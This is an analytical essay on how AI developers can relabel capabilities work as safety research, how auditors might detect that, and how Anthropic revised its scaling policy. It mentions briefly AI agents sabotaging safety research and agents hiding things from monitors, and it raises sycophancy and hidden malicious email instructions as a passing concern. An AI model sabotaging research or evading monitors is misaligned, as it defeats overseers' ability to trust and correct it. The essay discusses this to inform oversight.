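Employees can see more than the public and can punish a company for breaking its word. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

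Current employees have considerable power if they act together. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But the signatories asked for preparation and did not ask any company to change its safety share. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned the board's decision to remove the chief executive, which Sutskever had voted for.

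Employees who resign to enforce a pledge give up their influence inside the company. Leike's departure made the shortage of compute public, but it also removed one of the people best placed to argue for more. At least six other safety researchers left OpenAI within a few months. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements allowing OpenAI to take back their vested equity if they criticized it, and some of his sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing theirs. Altman said that the company had never enforced the clause and would change it. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours, which campaigns for AI safety, complained in its newsletter of dubious firings and new clauses gagging staff at leading companies.

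Employees would be more effective if companies gave them a figure to check and a protected right to report it. If OpenAI had published a schedule in July 2023 and allowed its staff to discuss it, any member of the Superalignment team could have said after the first quarter whether the company was on track.

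## Relabeling capabilities work as safety research

A published schedule gives employees and auditors a number to check, but a developer can reach that number either by moving labor to safety research or by changing what it counts. Relabeling means that the developer keeps running the same jobs on its chips but counts work it would have done anyway for capabilities or products as safety research.

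Honest dual-use work can look like relabeling to outsiders. It serves both safety and capabilities, but the developer does more of it, or does it differently, because of the pledge.

In substitution, the new safety work is real, but the developer cuts other safety work it would otherwise have done. Suppose a laboratory plans to raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 10 percent, and a foundation then lends it chips equal to another 5 percent. If the laboratory cancels its own increase, safety gets the equivalent of 11 percent instead of 10, so the foundation has supplied 5 percentage points but added only 1. An auditor who checks the projects one by one will find nothing wrong, because all the chips labeled "safety" are used for safety research.

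### A pledge kept on paper

A hypothetical laboratory uses 100,000 chips for research, 6,000 of them for safety. It pledges to raise safety's share of research compute to 30 percent. At the deadline, it reclassifies 18,000 chips' worth of existing work as safety, moves another 6,000 chips to new safety projects, and reports that it has met the pledge.

| Share of research compute | Before | As reported | By the old definition |
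|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6% | 30% | 12% |
| Everything else | 94% | 70% | 88% |

The laboratory has doubled its safety research, which is worth something, but it has moved only a quarter of the labor it promised.

In the running example, when the pledge comes due, keeping it is worth 36 to the developer and breaking it openly is worth 42. Suppose the developer instead moves a quarter of the promised labor and relabels the rest as safety research. If the effects are proportional to the labor moved, this gives a 56.25 percent chance of the prize and a 10.5 percent chance of catastrophe, which is worth 40.5 if the developer isn't caught. A penalty of 10 that is certain to follow an open breach reduces the value of breaking the pledge openly to 32, which makes undetected relabeling the best choice. To deter relabeling too, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 4.5.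 If an auditor would reject the new labels only one time in five, the penalty has to exceed 22.5.

The developer could have relabeled all 24 points and kept the full 42. By moving some labor instead, it loses 1.5 units but has real projects to show recruits and auditors.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

A developer is relabeling if it counts work toward its pledge that it would have done anyway. Whether a kind of work meets this test can change over time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presented its method as a way to align models with what users want. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Every company that sells a chatbot now has to train it to follow instructions, so a developer that counted this routine training toward a new pledge would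 be relabeling, even if the method began as alignment research.

Monitoring is a similar case when customers or regulators would not accept a product without it. Dean and Larsen put misuse classifiers in a separate category from research. Monitoring a company's own agents is harder to classify. If the company could not safely run its research agents without a monitor, the monitor is part of what capabilities research requires. But research on catching agents that hide things from the monitor may go beyond what the company needs to keep operating this year.

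Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help engineers find out why a training run went wrong, and it may also reveal that a model has hidden aims. A project that a product team requested for debugging would probably fail the counterfactual test, but it would be more likely to pass if it continued after the problem was solved.

Security protects trade secrets, so a developer would do much of it for commercial reasons. Defending a model against theft by a foreign government may require more security than those reasons justify, and only the extra work would count toward a promise to redirect labor to safety. Business customers also pay for robustness, such as a model's ability to ignore malicious instructions hidden in an email. The same research might help prevent a dangerous model from fooling an automated supervisor, but no customer yet pays for a project designed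 for that purpose. Because developers would do some of the work in both fields anyway, classifying a project as security or robustness does not show whether it counts.

An auditor cannot observe what the laboratory would have done without its pledge. Old budgets show what managers once intended, but a laboratory whose compute triples in a year would have changed its plans anyway. Rivals without a pledge could provide a comparison if they published comparable figures. The auditor could also ask the researchers, but they may not know, and they have a stake in the answer. Calibrated answers are also hard to get, and METR (2026) criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

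The test also rewards developers for neglecting safety until they make a pledge, because they can then claim credit for the whole increase. A developer that would have spent 30 percent on safety without a pledge gets no credit. Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids some of this problem, but only if the baseline is reliable.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, provides one possible baseline. It estimates that in the sample week of July 13 to 20, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, as did about 12 percent of the AI-driven part of that compute.

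Anthropic classified the work itself, using the best-effort labels that Gan describes. Its safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The most important rule, which Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, was to count computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and Anthropic therefore called its figures conservative.

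That rule limits relabeling, but someone still has to decide which aim is the main one. Work that mostly serves safety and also makes models somewhat more capable would presumably count as safety. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, so Anthropic's share would probably be lower under their rule.

Compute is also a poor measure of some kinds of safety work. Anthropic notes that some projects depend more on human expertise and that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

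The two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute. If it had used exactly half, safety's 12 percent of that half would account for the entire 6 percent, leaving no safety work in the other half. If it used a quarter, safety got about 4 percent of the rest. One possible reason for the difference is that large training runs use many chips and count as capabilities work, but need few agents.

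One week's figure cannot show a trend, and no standard method exists for comparing it with another company's. The figure may be most useful later, because Anthropic published it without making any reallocation pledge and so had less reason to stretch the definition than it would when a pledge came due. If Anthropic later reports 30 percent, outsiders can ask what the share would have been under the rule it used in July 2026.

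### Tax cuts for research, aid for schools

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues, 2021) measured relabeling on a large scale. A Chinese program cut the corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for firms whose R&D spending reached 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales, depending on the firm's size. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their size.

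Some of the firms had really done more research. But Chinese companies recorded research as part of their administrative expenses, and the economists found that the rest of that category fell abruptly at the threshold. This suggests that firms had relabeled ordinary office costs as research. Using a model of firms' choices, the economists estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research and development.

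An auditor of AI companies could look for the same sign. In the worked example, safety rises by 24 points and everything else falls by 24, but three quarters of the chips involved are still running the same code for the same people. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would record the owner, code and datasets of each research job, so an auditor could see when a job's label changed but the work did not.

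The Chinese result also gives some reason for optimism about numerical targets, since most of the reported research was real. It is hard to say whether AI companies would relabel more or less than the Chinese firms did. The economists identified a statistical pattern across thousands of firms that no single firm's accounts would reveal, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Safety research also resembles capabilities research more closely than research resembles office expenses.

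Studies of foreign aid provide evidence on substitution. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) examined loans earmarked for particular sectors in developing countries. Governments that received loans for agriculture, education or energy reduced their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere. Only loans for transport and communication raised spending in their sector by the full amount of the loan.

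Later findings on health aid are more mixed. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu et al., 2010) estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) reanalyzed the evidence and argued that this result depended on the treatment of outliers and doubtful data. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) found that technical cooperation in health and education, in which donors often supply experts or training directly, displaced little government spending.

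An AI laboratory has one budget and can change it every quarter, so outside support for its safety team could easily replace the laboratory's own spending. A donor can reduce this risk by requiring the laboratory to maintain its previous level of safety spending. But the laboratory in the earlier example would have met that requirement, because it maintained its 6 percent and canceled only an increase that the donor may never have heard about.

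### Benchmarks that improve by themselves

A developer can also present ordinary progress as a result of safety research. Ren et al. (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*. To measure general capability, they collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. They then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with this factor.

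Scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgment, closely followed models' general capabilities. A company could therefore improve its scores on these benchmarks simply by training a larger model. But on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models tended to do no better, or even worse.

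The method applies a version of the counterfactual test to results. It predicts a model's safety score from its general capability, and only improvement beyond that prediction is evidence of separate progress on safety. But a benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still matter for safety. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer, although a safety team may not deserve the credit. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important. The correlations came from models available by 2024 and could change as developers train models in new ways or start optimizing for a particular test.

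### Lists, auditors and results

The simplest protection against relabeling is to restate old figures whenever the definition changes, as companies do when they change an accounting method. In the worked example, applying the new definition to the laboratory's old figures would raise its starting share from 6 to 24 percent and shrink the announced increase from 24 points to 6. Restating the figures exposes existing work that has been relabeled, but it misses a new capabilities project that managers have called safety from the beginning.

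A narrow list of eligible work would exclude more of these projects. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies can't get around by reframing their activities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The definition that best meets their conditions would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they want to leave room for safety research and for outside access to models. If their categories are too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

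A company can satisfy a list of qualifying safety research without doing anything useful. If the list includes evaluations, the company can run the same evaluation thousands of times and report every hour of compute as safety work. It can also design a capabilities experiment around a listed topic. A strict list could also keep important work from counting toward the pledge, because nobody knows today which safety research will matter most at crunch time.

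Outside classifiers could use judgment instead of relying on a list. Dean and Larsen would sample 30 projects in proportion to the compute each one uses. If 5 percent of the compute outside capabilities research is mislabeled, the sample has a 79 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. In the worked example, 18 of the 30 safety points are relabeled, so about 18 of the 30 sampled projects would be mislabeled. The auditor would still have to recognize them from descriptions the company wrote.

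Outsiders need access to a company's internal work to recognize relabeling. Anthropic shared sensitive data with METR and let it interview researchers for a review, published in November 2026, of how fast the company was developing AI. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made the review harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. A company could give the same reason for not showing outsiders why it counted a project as safety. thezvi reports that the evaluators companies have promised to embed are not getting the same access as employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

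Dean and Larsen worry most about evasion that needs no explicit lie. A company might misclassify capabilities work or use computing capacity outside the reported total. They want companies to state that they do neither, so that a company doing either would at least have to lie rather than rely on ambiguity. The auditor's legal powers determine what it can demand to see and what happens after a false statement.

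Judging results instead of inputs would remove the reward for running useless evaluations. But a company could game such a system by choosing benchmarks that improve with general capability, as *Safetywashing* shows. Counting publications is no more reliable. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share of output had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI and, to a smaller extent, at Google DeepMind. According to the analysis, Anthropic's capabilities teams may simply have become more vocal, and a blog post and a paper are not equal units. A company judged by its publication counts could also split one safety project into several publications and leave its capabilities research unpublished.

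### A limit on capabilities research

A pledge could instead set a maximum for capabilities research. If all research compute goes to either safety or capabilities, limiting capabilities to 70 percent is the same as requiring at least 30 percent for safety. The laboratory in the worked example would appear to satisfy both rules while violating them. The rules differ when compute can also go elsewhere, for example to customers. The auditor then has to identify only capabilities research, and a company gains nothing by inflating the safety figure with useless work.

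But a maximum on capabilities' share of compute may do little for safety. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers and 7 to the classifiers that check for misuse. The remaining 7 raise the share for research with little effect on capabilities from 4 to 11 percent.

A company could also hide capabilities research in its work for customers. It could call an experiment product development, or use a model's conversations with users to train the model's successor. Dean and Larsen therefore count compute used to serve customers as capabilities work if it feeds back into training. The drawback of such a strict rule is that a safety project that improves capabilities even slightly would have to compete for chips under the limit. Gan finds that a regulator commits to too little safety work when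 that work also advances capabilities, which suggests that this drawback could be serious.

Better researchers could partly make up for fewer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving a company's compute for capabilities research would slow its progress by about 27 percent if labor stayed the same. The company could restore its former speed by increasing its effective labor by 76 percent, which it might achieve with agents that do better work on the same number of chips. Tadepalli still thinks the evidence favors limits on research compute. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have had reason to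 add.

Anthropic discussed both reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A limit on agents might be easier to check, because a log can record whether an agent or a person launched a job. But a company could have employees approve the agents' jobs and record them as their own. The limit would also lower safety's overall share of compute if Anthropic cut all its agents' projects by the same proportion and gave the chips to its other research, because safety took a larger share of AI-driven research than of the company's research as a whole in July.

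## Telling justified revision from opportunistic reneging

A developer that cannot meet its pledge by relabeling work can still rewrite the pledge, and sometimes it should. If the AI systems doing its safety research turned out to be sabotaging that research, nobody would want the developer to keep giving them chips because of an old promise. But if managers may change a promise whenever they have a good reason, they will find one in every close race, so nobody will trust the promise.

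### Contracts with gaps

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore explained in 1988 why even careful parties can't solve this by writing a better contract. In their model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract, and each then spends money that pays off only if they trade with each other. A supplier might build a machine that makes parts for one customer, for example. The contract is rough because they can't list every possibility beforehand and a court couldn't verify which one had occurred. They renegotiate it once they learn what the part is worth and what it costs to make. Each expects the other to capture some of the return on its spending, so both spend too little.

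A researcher who turns down other jobs because of a reallocation pledge is in the supplier's position. If she expects the developer to reopen the pledge at crunch time, she will give up less for it now. She also has less protection than the supplier, because the buyer needs the supplier's agreement to change their contract, but a developer can revise a public pledge alone.

Hart and Moore argued in 2008 that people judge what they get against what the contract led them to expect. A loose contract adapts better to events, but each side may expect it to be read in their favor, and whoever is disappointed may cooperate only grudgingly afterward.

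### Exceptions with a price

A promise can allow for exceptions without listing them if whoever made it loses something by using one. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 paper on monetary policy, a government makes low inflation believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a loss if it does. After an ordinary economic shock, overruling would gain the government less than it would lose, so the banker decides freely. After a very large shock, the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann found that the best size for the loss is above zero but finite, because the appointment would be pointless if overruling involved no loss, and an infinite loss would prevent the government from responding to a disaster.

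The penalty of 10 in the running example works similarly, since the developer chooses to pay it only when safety labor is useless. But suppose safety labor is useful and the prize has doubled to 200. Keeping the pledge is then worth 90 − 9 = 81 and breaking it is worth 120 − 18 = 102, so the developer comes out 11 ahead by breaking it, even after paying the penalty. Breaking the pledge is just as dangerous for everyone else as before the prize doubled.

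In Lohmann's model, overruling the central banker brings a large gain only when the economy is in serious trouble, whereas an AI developer may gain a lot from abandoning its promise just because there is more money to make.

### Six tests

Six questions help to separate justified revisions from opportunistic ones, although each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

**Was the circumstance foreseeable when the company made the promise?** If so, people gave the company credit for a promise that covered it. But some foreseeable events are still good excuses. Data center fires are foreseeable, yet a developer that loses half its chips in one may reasonably suspend its safety projects for a few weeks while it restores service to hospitals.

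**Did the promise contain the exception from the start?** A written exception lets people decide how much the promise is worth before they rely on it. But a broadly worded exception can pass this test and still allow opportunistic reneging. A developer that reserves the right to suspend its pledge "if competitive conditions require" has disclosed the exception and can use it whenever it likes.

**Did the company announce the change before the promise began to constrain it?** An early announcement gives others time to respond. Late changes deserve more suspicion, but some are sensible. Anthropic's safety policy once required the company to test its models every three months. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. An early change can also be opportunistic. In the running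 example, the developer gains its 10 units as soon as people believe the pledge, so it could withdraw months before crunch time and keep them.

A decision to revise a promise deserves more suspicion when the people who made it stand to gain, because people are poor judges of excuses that benefit them. But managers who discover that their safety agents are sabotaging research should stop them immediately, even if the chips then go to serving paying customers.

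**Did the company give anything up when it changed its promise, or offer a substitute?** A company that accepts a loss to get out of a promise shows that it isn't acting on a whim, but it may still be acting opportunistically. The developer whose prize doubled passes this test and is still breaking its word for gain.

**Would those who relied on the promise have accepted the exception at the time?** Suppose researchers joined a company because it promised to fund a particular method of making AI safe. They would have rejected an exception that let the company drop the method. If the method later proves worthless, dropping it is justified anyway, because they would have objected only because they and the company mistakenly believed the method was worth funding.

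The question about reliance comes closest to what makes a revision fair, because it is about whether the company is taking back something it gave in exchange for trust. It is also the hardest to answer, because people asked years later may misremember what they would have accepted. Outsiders can more often check the answers to the other five questions.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

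Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the most prominent test case. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. In February 2026 the company replaced this system with version 3.0.

The earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had escape clauses, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI.

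| Version | Main promise | When Anthropic could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
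| 3.0 (February 2026) | Maintain current safeguards, and delay for stronger ones only in two situations | Whenever neither situation applies |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy also turns many of Anthropic's earlier commitments to stronger safeguards, including security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations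 for the whole industry.

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company is going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly.

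The policy has kept changing. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. The same version narrowed another safeguard, staff access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised in version 3.0 to give these to all staff with regular clearance, but in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the rest.

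### How the rewrite fares on the tests

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. The company could foresee this in 2023. METR had developed the idea of such policies with Holden Karnofsky, and that year it published suggested wording for cases where careful developers slow down and careless ones rush ahead. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0.

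Karnofsky's other reasons were newer. He had hoped tests would reveal a clear line between safe and dangerous models early enough for governments to act. But nine months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and after a well-funded trial, the company still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky now expects a long period in which a company can't prove its models either safe or dangerous. He thought a company that paused alone then would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also concluded that Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed thieves in the time available unless it stopped development, perhaps for years, or did something nearly as costly.

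The written exceptions partly support Anthropic. The 2024 clause covered a rival without equivalent safeguards, so the company could have kept its promise and invoked the clause when it needed to. Invoking it would have obliged Anthropic to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Instead, Anthropic changed the default. Williams and Freund point out that it used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. The old default would have kept the stronger safeguards in place, but the new one doesn't require them.

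The timing could have been worse. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it had not yet faced the choice between pausing alone and going ahead, and Karnofsky thought that a change at the last possible moment would have sent competitors a much worse signal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that the announcement came on the day the US defense secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the ultimatum probably doesn't explain it.

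One smaller duty was much closer to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. On February 10 Anthropic judged that its latest model could not replace such a researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the duty. The loss may have been small, because Anthropic had separately promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model.

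The rewrite does worst on who decided it. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider had to agree, and everyone who owned part of the company stood to gain from removing a possible pause.

The Risk Reports and the Roadmap give outsiders new information, but as substitutes they replace a limit on what Anthropic may do with a description of what it is doing. Williams and Freund consider both valuable, although Anthropic sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached one goal in October, almost three months early. It had promised an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward program. The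 early success may reflect good work or an easy goal, though Anthropic had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

People who relied on the policy disagree about what it promised. Critics say that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the company had bound itself, and that some people chose careers on that basis. thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but still counts them as broken. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and thinks there is probably some truth in the critics' charge, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. A recruit who had read the 2024 clause would have known that the pause was conditional, but one who had relied on what employees said would probably not have accepted a policy that made going ahead the default.

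Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also suggest Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals.

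The tests give a mixed result. Anthropic had learned something about the limits of its own tests and had good reason to drop security requirements that it could not meet. The case for dropping the pause is weaker, because it rests mainly on competition, which Anthropic had already taken into account when it made the promise. Announcing the change openly let people stop relying on the pause, but it could not compensate those who had already relied on it.

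### When declaring the trigger is costly

Karnofsky gave another reason for the rewrite, which applies to any promise that depends on the promisor's own judgment. Anthropic's policy could have forced it to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he believed the pressure was distorting its assessments. He argued that Anthropic could describe the danger more honestly if declaring a threshold crossed had a milder consequence.

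The running example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose the developer must move its labor once it declares that crunch time has begun, and that moving it lowers the developer's payoff by 6. A judgment about what a model can do is hard to prove wrong. If outsiders could expose a dishonest judgment only 10 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 60 to make the developer declare honestly.

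The obvious reply is that milder consequences make honesty easier by making it matter less. A company that admits its models are dangerous and then carries on has informed the public, but the danger remains. thezvi also relays an objection from a commenter, aysja, that it is itself a warning sign if Anthropic can't trust its own measurements when a pause depends on them. The argument could equally support keeping the consequence and letting somebody else decide when it applies.

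Events since February fit Karnofsky's prediction but don't prove it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In an example from version 3.4, developers normally increase the effective scale of their training ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

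Under the old policy, declaring that the equivalent threshold had been met could have forced a pause, so the new policy's milder consequence may have made the November declaration easier. But AI had also advanced since February, and version 3.4 lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration. The statement to investors relied on expected progress. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

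A company may be tempted to avoid even a mild consequence. Zinner reports that in a document dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The assessment and the filing can both be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress. But version 3.4 requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one or a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A company could therefore announce that its research had reached the danger level and still argue that none of its models had triggered the mandatory review.

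Splitting the trigger into steps would help a little. If six triggers each moved a sixth of the promised labor, each would cost the developer about 1, so a penalty above 10 per trigger would be enough. The penalties would still total 60, but if the chances of detection are independent, a developer that concealed all six triggers would have a 47 percent chance of being caught at least once. People could then respond before the later steps fell due.

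Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The company can therefore show restraint after giving up its general promise to pause. But it chose when to do so, and halting public releases does not by itself move any research labor to safety.

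### A pledge that expects a close rival

Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at crunch time, so a developer that makes a reallocation pledge today can't later treat a close rival as new information. If it wants an exception for close rivals, it should write one into the pledge and accept that the pledge will earn less trust. In the running example, a promise that applied only when the rival was distant earned 5 units of trust instead of 10.

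The conditions in version 3.0 would make a poor model for such an exception. Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If Cotra is right, a safety share with that condition would almost never apply when it was most needed.

A developer might answer that the exception protects the public, because a careless rival could win instead. In the running example, keeping the pledge lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points and the developer's chance of winning by 15. Suppose the risk figure leaves out any difference between the developer and its rival. Keeping the pledge would then increase the total risk only if the rival's victory were more than 40 percentage points likelier to end in catastrophe than the developer's own, because 15 percent of 40 is 6. Some rivals might be that dangerous, but a developer that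 claims so should have to give evidence.

A better exception would allow a limited reduction instead of a full release. A developer that pledged 30 percent of its research compute could reserve the right to drop to 20 percent for a month, provided that it published its reasons and needed outside approval to renew the reduction. The 20 percent minimum would work like the floor on investment that Williams and Freund propose. The closest equivalent in Version 3.0 makes one of the company's officers responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, but it doesn't define "sufficient".

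If the developer can divert chips from serving customers without delaying any new capability, as in Gan's scenario, it may not need to reduce its safety share. A pledge could therefore require a developer facing a close rival to divert those chips before it cuts safety research.

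## Handing the allocation decision to an independent authority

A developer could require approval from a person or body outside management before it reduces its safety share. It could go further and hand that person or body the whole allocation decision. Governments did something similar when they made central banks independent.

### Appointing someone who cares more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can sometimes gain by appointing a central banker who differs from it by putting "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to employment.

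In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank with no reputation to protect chooses inflation of b/a, where a is the harm from inflation and b the benefit of a surprise. Suppose the government appoints a banker who considers inflation twice as harmful as the government does. She chooses b/(2a), and people expect this without having to trust her to resist temptation, because she is doing what she prefers. Judged by the government's own values, the loss falls to a quarter of what it was.

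The central banker's preferences also have a drawback. After a large shock to supply, such as a jump in the price of oil, she will accept more job losses to keep prices steady than the government would. Rogoff therefore found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on controlling inflation.

In the running example, anyone who put the loss from a catastrophe above 250 would keep the pledge. The managers put it at 150, so they would break it. For a decision-maker who puts the loss at 400, keeping the pledge is worth 45 − 24 = 21 and breaking it is worth 60 − 48 = 12, so they keep it. With that person deciding, the developer ends up with 46 instead of 42 by the managers' figures.

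Suppose safety labor is half as useful as expected and lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points instead of 6. Keeping the pledge then makes sense only to someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe above 500. The decision-maker who puts it at 400 would release the labor. One who puts it at 600 would keep the labor on safety, leaving the developer with 31.5 on the day instead of 42. That is a mistake from the developer's point of view, but perhaps not from the public's. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 in total harm, lowering the risk by three points is worth 30 to the public, twice the 15 that the developer gives up through its smaller chance of the prize. If the labor lowered the risk by only one point, it would be worth 10 to the public, but a decision-maker who put the loss at 2,000 would still keep it on safety.

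*Do We Really Need Central Bank Independence?* (Hayo and Hefeker, 2001) points out that almost all the models assume people can observe how strongly a central banker dislikes inflation. In practice, nobody can measure this in a candidate, so a government may appoint someone too strict or too lenient and find out afterward.

A more basic objection is that whoever delegates a decision can take it back. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, recalls that referees of his 1985 paper called an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever convenient. The economist Bennett McCallum similarly argued that delegation only moves the credibility problem to another level. Rogoff answers that independence creates friction, which may be enough. In the running example, managers who would gain 6 by taking the decision back will leave it with the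 authority if they would lose more than 6 in the process.

### Where the friction comes from

An authority's independence depends on who appoints and removes its members, who pays for it, what it can find out, what it can order, and who can abolish it.

A government that can remove an authority's members can defeat any legal guarantee of its independence. Hayo and Hefeker describe how the government of Belarus jailed the president of its central bank, which was highly independent in law, and replaced him with the finance minister. Refusing to reappoint someone is a gentler method. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) cites India in 2016. For two decades, every governor of its central bank had received a two-year extension after a first term of three years, but Raghuram Rajan came under public attack as his first term drew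 to a close. A single long term removes this pressure, since members who can't be reappointed have no reason to please the government in the hope of another term.

Management could cut the funding of an authority that had to request money every year, and could mislead one that had no staff to check management's claims. An authority over compute would need its own engineers and direct access to records of what each chip is doing.

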